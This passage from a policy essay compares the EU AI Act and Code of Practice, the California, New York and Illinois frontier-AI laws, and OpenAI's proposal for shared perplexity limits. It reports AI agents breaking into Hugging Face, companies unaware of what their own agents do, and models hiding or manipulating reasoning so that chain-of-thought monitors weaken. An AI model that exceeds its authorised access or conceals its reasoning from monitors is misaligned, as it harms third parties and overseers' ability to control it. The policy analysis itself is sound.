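The wording is not always precise. The ban on manipulation, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, covers only techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". That is no clearer than "substantially" in the scientists' Beijing statement, but in the EU somebody has the job of interpreting it. The Commission has published non-binding guidelines on the prohibitions, and *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that each situation needs its own assessment. States can accept a vague word more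 easily when they share regulators and courts, and the signatories of a global agreement probably would not share them.

Nearly all the bans concern what people do to other people with AI. The list is close to the one Global Partners Digital wants worldwide, but it has little in common with the Beijing lines. Article 5 does not mention biological weapons, cyber attacks or systems that escape human control. The Act deals with those dangers separately, through duties on model developers.

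| | Prohibited practices | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | uses of AI, such as social scoring | dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons |
| Who sets the limit | legislators | each developer |
| Can safeguards make it lawful? | no | yes |
| Applies since | February 2025 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Largest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

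In both columns the higher amount applies, which is the percentage for any company with turnover above €500 million. A large company could therefore be fined more than twice as much for selling a social-scoring tool as for failing to control a model able to help with a biological weapon.

The Act's prohibitions and its risk-assessment duties come closest to overlapping on manipulation, which is both a banned practice and a risk that developers must assess. Even there, the ban applies to finished systems and the people who sell or use them, while the assessment covers what the underlying model could do. The other major risks have no matching prohibition. For example, the Act has no rule that a model must never help anyone build a biological weapon. A developer whose model gave such help would break the Act only if it had assessed the risk or protected against it inadequately.

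### Who has the extra duties

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Further duties apply to models "with systemic risk", roughly those at the frontier. Their developers must test the models, including by deliberate attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and other cyber threats, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out. Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer.

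The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the computing threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

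Legislators did not specify how far a developer must reduce a risk. The Commission asked independent experts to work out the practical details with companies and civil society, and published the result, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. Yoshua Bengio had joined the call for the Beijing red lines the year before, but the chapter contains no red lines of that kind.

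### From a named risk to a release

Suppose a company has signed the Code and is preparing to sell a model that may help people make biological weapons. It first needs a framework, much like those companies promised at Seoul. The framework must describe the company's risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, and how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, which gives the regulator some warning. The company must send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming the framework.

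The company then identifies the risks, which must include the four that the Code specifies: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It has some discretion over what else to include. METR's template framework, based mainly on the Code's third draft, uses the same four risks and leaves the wording of the tiers to each developer.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios, tests the model, builds a risk model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. This resembles deriving capability thresholds from a limit on risk, but without the limit. The estimate does not have to be a number, so a company can call the probability "unlikely" and the impact "high" and still comply.

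The decision about what is acceptable comes in Measure 4.1. For each of the four specified risks, the company must define tiers that meet three conditions:

- They describe what the model is capable of, though they may also take in its behavioural tendencies or estimates of risk.
- They are measurable.
- At least one of them is a tier that the model has not reached.

For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and why that method is sound. It must also add a safety margin, because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and users may get round the safeguards.

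Samwald and colleagues do not define "acceptable" or give a maximum probability or number of deaths. For the biological weapon, the experts named the danger and the company decides everything else, including how many extra attacks would be too many. In a hybrid design, states would at least have written down the outcome the company must prevent.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This is firmer than the same companies' promises at Seoul because it applies to every decision to proceed, not only "in the extreme".

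Measure 4.2 contains no exception for developers in a close race with rivals. This matters for Anthropic, which signed the Code and later gave up its own pledge to pause. Anthropic could perhaps take its rivals' behaviour into account when it defines an acceptable risk, but it would have to justify that to the AI Office.

Before release, the company gives the Office a report on the model. It must contain:

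- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
- an account of how the company took its decision, and whether anyone outside influenced it
- the results of its tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one
- a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards
- any available reports by outside evaluators.

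OpenAI did not publish a pass mark for Astra's safeguards. In a report of this kind, OpenAI would have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable, but the explanation would go to officials and the public would get at most a summary.

The company can still change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if something such as a serious incident casts doubt on it, and record how and why each version differs from the last. Samwald and colleagues require every version to be "state-of-the-art", but they do not forbid a company from raising a threshold.

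### Signatories, refusals and two sets of criteria

Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that have signed the Code. Mistral also signed the Seoul commitments, but METR found no published framework from it. As a signatory of the Code, Mistral must write a framework and show it to a regulator if it sells a model with systemic risk.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected especially to the copyright rules. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act. They may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out, but they have to devise those methods themselves.

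The duties also apply to Chinese developers that sell in Europe, hardly any of which were covered by the Seoul commitments. Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight developers' frameworks with the Code's measures and listed no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, differ on cyber offence, one of the four specified risks. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's framework has two levels for it and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has none. Signatories must have measurable tiers for each specified risk, so Anthropic would fall short of Measure 4.1 if judged by that version alone.

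OpenAI's Astra has already reached Critical, the highest level in the company's framework, but Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. If OpenAI offers Astra in the EU under the Code, it needs a level above Critical, which the 2025 framework does not contain. The rule is sensible because a company that has run out of levels has no advance description of what would be too dangerous and has to make one up when the next model arrives.

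Either company may have given the AI Office a fuller framework than its public one. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether they comply.

OpenAI and Anthropic are closer on chemical and biological weapons. Both describe help to people with little expertise, but they measure it differently. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at the tools of 2021, so small gains from successive models add up, whereas Anthropic compares people who have the model with people who do not. Both methods can reasonably count as "measurable", but a model could pass one and fail the other, and the Code does not settle which baseline is right.

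### What the regulator can refuse or impose

A company that follows the Code notifies the AI Office of its framework and its report on each model, but does not have to wait for approval of either. The Office therefore cannot block a release simply by declining to approve the company's tiers.

The Office can also find that a company failed to reduce a risk adequately even if it completed every step in the Code, because following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it can "restrict, withdraw or even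 recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

These powers come close to a veto over a company's criteria, though mostly after the fact. To use them on a model that has caused no harm, officials would need to argue that the company's idea of acceptable risk was wrong, and neither the Act nor the Code gives a figure to support that argument.

Article 56 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also lets the Commission write common rules for carrying out the developers' duties, without a new law, if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The Commission and the board of member states' representatives judged the Code adequate in August 2025, so this power remains unused. If the Commission used it, it could perhaps replace each company's tiers with common ones set by the Commission. That possibility gives companies a reason to keep their own criteria adequate.

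The Code's chairs and vice-chairs wanted a milder version of this to be routine. They recommended reviewing the safety chapter regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. Two years is quick for legislation, but Anthropic has revised its policy far more often.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate them, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have a longer transition period.

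The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent another set, on copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries or taken part in informal talks with the Office. A request does not imply that a company has done anything wrong.

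By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had reported similar incidents during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official conceded that the rules do not apply during testing, but said that they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

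The official's answer is understandable, but under it the law would begin to apply only after the safeguards had failed. Samwald and colleagues take a wider view, in which companies assess risks throughout development. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted this when they signed the Code. However, the Code is only a way of showing compliance with the Act, so if the lawyers are right, the Commission may be unable to enforce the commitment to assess risks throughout development.

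The Commission's actions in October still seem to have consisted of questions, although several outlets described them as an investigation. On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Diário de Notícias reported this in *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, based on a briefing by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. She said all the companies had answered the August requests and the Office was analysing the replies.

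Virkkunen also said that the two companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported from the same briefing that, in her view, companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. That is a serious problem for a system built on self-reporting, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Virkkunen described formal investigations as a possible next step.

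That step may be close. According to Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month. No fine, restriction or recall under the model rules had become public by then.

Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that, under draft procedural rules, the five-year limit for imposing a fine would restart with each of six kinds of investigative step, up to a maximum of ten years. A fine imposed years after a model's release can still deter a company, but only the powers to restrict or recall could affect that model.

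### Will companies choose lenient criteria?

The obvious objection to Measure 4.1 is that companies will write criteria their own models pass. They want to sell the models, and neither the legislators nor the experts gave them a limit.

Defenders of the Code answer first that companies have to commit themselves in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that developers set their own acceptable level of risk, but argues that fixing the level beforehand prevents them from shifting it at the moment of release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes the same point about tiers. Committing in advance is a real improvement on judging each model as it comes, but it can constrain companies very little, because a company may revise its framework shortly before a release if it records the change and gives its reasons.

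The other answer is that the regulator can review the criteria. The AI Office receives complete frameworks from competing companies, which no outsider does. If one company stops at a level of ability that another allows, the office can ask the second to justify its limit. Over time, this could push companies towards common thresholds without anyone negotiating them. But the requirement to be "state-of-the-art" applies mainly to methods, such as testing and risk modelling, so a company could estimate a risk with excellent methods and then accept far too much of it.

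Outside evaluators make the review more credible. After release, a company must normally give an adequate number of them free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and in most cases it cannot delay their publications by more than 30 business days. The evaluators can show that a model has reached a tier or that users can easily defeat its safeguards, but not that the company put the tier in the wrong place.

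The Office also needs enough people. In July 2025, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs said its staff were exceptional but "not many", and endorsed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 and the whole team for the Act to 200. They wanted it to recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, with higher pay and faster hiring. A scientific panel of 60 experts now also advises the Commission. Political support matters too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

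Virkkunen suspected that companies' warnings about their own systems might be partly marketing, but she said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported. That test is simpler than any in the Code and, taken literally, would have kept Astra out of Europe. Measure 4.1 would allow Astra if OpenAI could justify its safeguards, and the Commission must decide whether the justification is good enough. The planned proceedings might be its first opportunity to do so, although it could decide them on security failures or incomplete incident reports without ruling on how much risk is acceptable.

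## State laws in the United States: a legal definition of catastrophe, company-written frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws under which legislators describe the danger and developers write the thresholds. No foreign government has agreed to these laws, so they are not an international minimum, although a foreign developer that offers its models in those states may have to comply. One useful difference from the EU's approach is that the legislators define a catastrophe numerically.

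The three states' laws together amount to a de facto national standard because developers will offer the same systems in those states as everywhere else, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first law of its kind in the country, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

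California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers must publish a framework, and only they can be fined. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't.

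The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
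- evade the control of its developer or user.

These are three of the four risks that the EU's Code specifies, and the fourth is manipulation. The phrase "single incident" narrows the definition further. If a model helped with ten separate attacks that each killed ten people, none of them would be large enough to meet the definition.

SB 53 sets a number for the severity of the harm but not for its probability, so it leaves open whether a one-in-a-million chance of 51 deaths is "material". The law still requires large developers to describe their thresholds for much smaller disasters than those in OpenAI's framework of April 2025, which was written around harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

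The definition also guards against the loophole that worried Raman and colleagues, in which a developer compares its model only with those already on the market. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same instructions.

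Each large developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including:

- how it defines its capability thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them
- which safeguards it then applies
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased model weights
- how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

Nobody has to approve the thresholds. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Unlike the EU, California has no regulator that receives a company's full case for releasing a model.

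Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count as critical safety incidents only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which is not known to have injured anyone.

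The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that can be fined, whereas the maximum fine in the EU is at least 3% of revenue.

### Whether SB 53 forbids any outcome

SB 53 forbids developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk and from retaliating against safety staff who report a danger. It also forbids large developers from breaking their own frameworks. If a model contributed to 60 deaths, its developer would have to report the incident, but the incident itself would not violate SB 53. Other laws, such as those on negligence, might still apply. The legislature said it intended "to create more transparency" and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

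The figure of 50 deaths therefore determines what a framework must be about. It does not limit the risk a developer may take.

SB 53 turns a company's framework into a legal obligation, much as The Future Society's experts later recommended. Companies can still weaken their commitments, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. SB 53 allows such a change if the company publishes the new version and a justification, which the attorney general has no power to reject.

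OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development" but interpreted it narrowly. No regulator had to approve that interpretation in advance. But if OpenAI relies on the same document to comply with SB 53, the attorney general could sue, and a judge would have to decide what "halt" required. The remedy would be a fine, since the statute gives the state no power to block or withdraw a model.

### The ban that New York passed and then removed

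As passed by the legislature, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

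Each developer would have written its own safety protocol, including the tests for deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. The attorney general could have asked a court to order a developer to stop a violation and to impose penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The ban would also have covered a developer's own use of its model, except for training and evaluation.

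This was very close to a hybrid design, but for a single US state. Legislators named the outcome, developers chose the tests and safeguards, and a court could overrule the developers' choices. The ban was a limit on risk, not a red line on any capability, because a dangerous model with good safeguards might pose no unreasonable risk.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Her complaint was fair, because a developer could not know before a release whether a judge would find the risk unreasonable. Courts also decide what is unreasonable in negligence cases, but usually after an accident and with many earlier cases to guide them.

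Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. The bill's sponsors won some changes. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, including those they only reasonably believe have happened, and must describe "in detail" how they handle risks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. But the final law dropped the ban on releasing unsafe models instead of specifying it more precisely.

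Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the earlier article. The only remaining bar on deployment is that a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The closing sections of New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also allow the office to write rules, but the additional requirements mentioned there concern reporting and publication.

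| | California SB 53 | New York, as passed | New York, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries in the definition | more than 50 | 100 or more | more than 50 | more than 50 |
| Ban on release | none | if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | only without a disclosure statement | only without a disclosure statement |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
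| Compulsory outside audit | no | no | no | yearly from 2028 |
| Largest penalty for most violations | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The same amendment that removed New York's ban also made its definition of catastrophe stricter, lowering the threshold from 100 casualties to just over 50. Agreeing on a low number was easy once the law forbade nothing at that threshold. If diplomats ever negotiate an international floor, they could face the same temptation to announce an impressive definition without prohibiting anything.

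The episode also shows how a weak first text can limit later ones. Route Fifty reported that California had changed SB 53 significantly at the urging of powerful developers before passing it. Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of RAISE's sponsors, said some in the industry were then treating SB 53 as a "ceiling". He saw the New York deal as proof that SB 53 was only a first step. He was right about incident reporting, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' required frameworks as identical.

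This is one state's experience, and an international ban might be easier in one respect. A governor who bans risky releases alone may fear that AI companies will move elsewhere, and a ban that applied everywhere would remove that fear. But RAISE had already passed both houses of a legislature, and no international prohibition on these risks has got that far.

### Private bodies that write the criteria

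Under all three laws, a company can comply with thresholds that are far too lenient, because nobody has the job of judging them. One way to fill this gap is for government to state the outcome to avoid and license private organisations to write the technical criteria and check developers against them. Unlike in the basic hybrid design, developers would no longer write their own thresholds.

California's SB 813 was initially close to this model. In 2025 the bill would have let private bodies certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection in civil lawsuits, according to the summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a later draft, which would have created a state commission on AI standards and allowed audits against an "advanced safety standard".

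The law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is much more modest. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no commission, no legal protection and no outcome that verifiers must help to prevent. It instructs the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", and gives it until 1 January 2028 to write the rules:

- Applicants must show that they are competent and propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they would use.
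- The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and are independent of the companies they assess.
- Verifiers may charge market rates, but their pay may not depend on the result.
- The agency must have procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, for example over misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.
- Working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts will advise on standards.

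Developers don't have to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". On the same day, Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported.

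Illinois, unlike California, requires independent safety audits of frontier developers. It became the first state to do so when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, every large developer must hire an auditor once a year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, though the developer may require that the documents stay on its premises. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

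However, the Illinois auditor checks compliance with the law's section on frameworks, which leaves the thresholds to the developer. If a company's policy tolerated a model that doubles an attacker's chances, the auditor could still confirm that the company had followed its policy. In California, by contrast, a verifier proposes its own methods, but developers can ignore the verifier.

The two laws might eventually work together, since a developer could hire a verifier designated in California for its Illinois audit. SB 813 encourages the agency to accept audits that companies have already commissioned for similar purposes. Both schemes are due to be ready at about the same time. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the Illinois audit duty starts a year after most of the law, which gives auditors time to build expertise. An earlier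 draft of SB 53 would have delayed audits until 2030 for the same reason, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but legislators dropped the audits.

### Would verifiers compete on leniency?

One argument for verifiers is that developers profit from the releases they judge, and governments often lack the staff to check them. California's working group on AI policy called independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare", as quoted in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Some participants at the Athens session on red lines also wanted to license private bodies to do testing.

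Verifiers could also help when two honest developers derive different thresholds from the same limit. A verifier that assessed several companies could apply the same risk model to all of them, and could revise its methods faster than a legislature could amend a statute.

Developers choose and pay their verifiers, so they can pick a lenient one. For example, one verifier might fail any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by 25 percentage points or more, while a competitor allows increases of up to 40. A developer whose model adds 30 points would hire the competitor. If enough developers did the same, the stricter verifier would have to relax its criteria or lose its business. Credit-rating agencies faced a similar criticism after the 2008 financial crisis because the banks whose products they rated were also their customers.

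Both states forbid payment that depends on the result, but a verifier could still be lenient in the hope that the customer will return next year. California's agency can remove a verifier that fails to follow "appropriate standards", and it will see summaries of every verifier's methods, so it could notice that one was unusually lenient. It could also set a minimum level of strictness in its criteria, but SB 813 does not require it to.

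Developers would have had more reason to look for a lenient verifier under the 2025 version of SB 813, because certification would have protected them in court. The final law offers a smaller reward, so developers have less reason to seek a lenient verifier or to hire one at all. The problem is also less serious in Illinois, where auditors apply the statute and the company's own framework, although a lenient auditor could still interpret "substantial compliance" loosely.

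A better remedy would be for the state to assign each developer a verifier and pay the verifier from a levy. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers to cover the cost of administering their laws, so they would have a mechanism for this. The state would also have to define the unacceptable outcome. Otherwise even independent verifiers would be deciding how much risk the public should bear, a value judgement that a hybrid design reserves for governments.

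### OpenAI's request for a parallel route

Seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane (2025), sent him a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Lehane recommended that California treat developers as compliant with its own requirements if they sign a parallel framework such as the EU's Code, or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it intended to sign the Code, and it already worked with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on testing.

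Lehane argued that this would avoid duplication and that federal agencies can run tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. He also warned that Chinese companies would probably not obey state laws and would benefit if the laws burdened their American competitors.

The point about testing is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the whole request. Lehane asked California to accept a company's signature on a code, and a company can sign a code without following it. An agreement to let a federal agency test models does not necessarily require a company to publish its thresholds, which is SB 53's main requirement.

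California's legislators allowed a much narrower substitution, in which the state may accept a federal rule in place of its own incident-reporting requirements if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this route and breaks the federal rule also violates California law. New York has a similar provision but also requires copies of the reports. Illinois allows a federal regime to replace more of its law, but only if that regime also requires equivalent independent audits. None of the three provisions covers the EU's Code.

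The same technique could link regimes across borders without a treaty if one government accepted compliance with another's rules and punished breaches of them at home. California would gain in one respect from recognising the EU's Code, which lets a company proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. But the company's detailed reports go to the AI Office in Brussels, so California's attorney general might have to enforce the Code without seeing the evidence unless the two authorities agreed to share it.

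Mutual recognition also cannot create a prohibition that neither side has. If California and the EU accepted each other's rules, developers would have less paperwork but would still decide for themselves how great a risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

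## OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 for limits shared by developers

The laws of California, New York and Illinois leave each large developer to set its own thresholds. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on some thresholds together and stop at them until they have better ways to monitor what their models do. The proposal mostly covers the developers' part of a hybrid design, setting thresholds, because it did not ask governments to decide first what those thresholds should prevent.

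### The limit and the milestone

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki hopes this will lead to a framework for setting further limits.

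His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the method of reading a model's written reasoning that OpenAI used on Astra. The method is getting weaker, as Pachocki (2026) explained in *An Alien Mind*, a September essay. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training, which may teach a model to hide things. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, also let newer models do much more without writing any reasoning.

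That last reason gives the proposal some logic, because perplexity tracks progress in pretraining, which is part of what makes the monitors less useful. It makes sense to hold back pretraining until somebody has improved the monitors. Pachocki also thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce many advances in pretraining, too quickly for work on alignment and monitoring to keep up.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, followed on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and would judge the first threshold mainly on whether people can monitor the model. They also want to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human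 control. This goes further than Pachocki's proposal, because a limit relative to people might still stop a developer that had met his milestone with an excellent new monitor.

A good deal is still open:

- **The number and the date.** Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a time when it might take effect, as do Rosario (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. The post of 30 November does not supply them either.
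- **The test for the milestone.** A "successor" to today's monitors could be slightly better or very much better, and somebody would have to decide which is enough.
- **The other measurements.** Neither text lists them.
- **Enforcement.** OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments might do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

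NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced a post in which Altman called the limit relative to people "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Leaving the details open is reasonable in a first proposal, but a developer could endorse everything OpenAI has published so far without changing its plans.

### How perplexity works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity uses only the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next.

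Suppose a text has four words, each one token, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5.

1. Multiply the four probabilities. The result is 1/128, or about 0.0078, which is the probability the model gave to the whole text.
2. Take the fourth root, because there are four words. This gives about 0.30, the model's typical probability for the right word.
3. Divide 1 by that number (before rounding). The perplexity is about 3.4.

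On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely words. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1.

OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the average error that pretraining reduces. For the four words, it is about 1.21. The table converts OpenAI's figures back to perplexity, assuming the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

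| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| a later model used on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | unknown |

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in the range of the last row, but doesn't know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. That range is 0.06 to 0.08 away from 0.76, about the distance from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Developers may have little time to agree on a limit before one of them reaches it.

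Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted the abilities from the scores. He therefore cannot use the method Koessler and colleagues recommend, which is to derive a limit by working back from a harm. A perplexity limit is a precaution against abilities that nobody has identified. This is an advantage over the companies' existing frameworks, which contain thresholds only for dangers that somebody has anticipated.

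Perplexity also improves on computing power, which the EU and California use to decide which models need extra attention, because it reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, in a reply collected by the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, though he was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for a limit. A developer can also watch the score during training and stop the run, whereas an uplift trial needs a model that people can already use.

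### What the score leaves out
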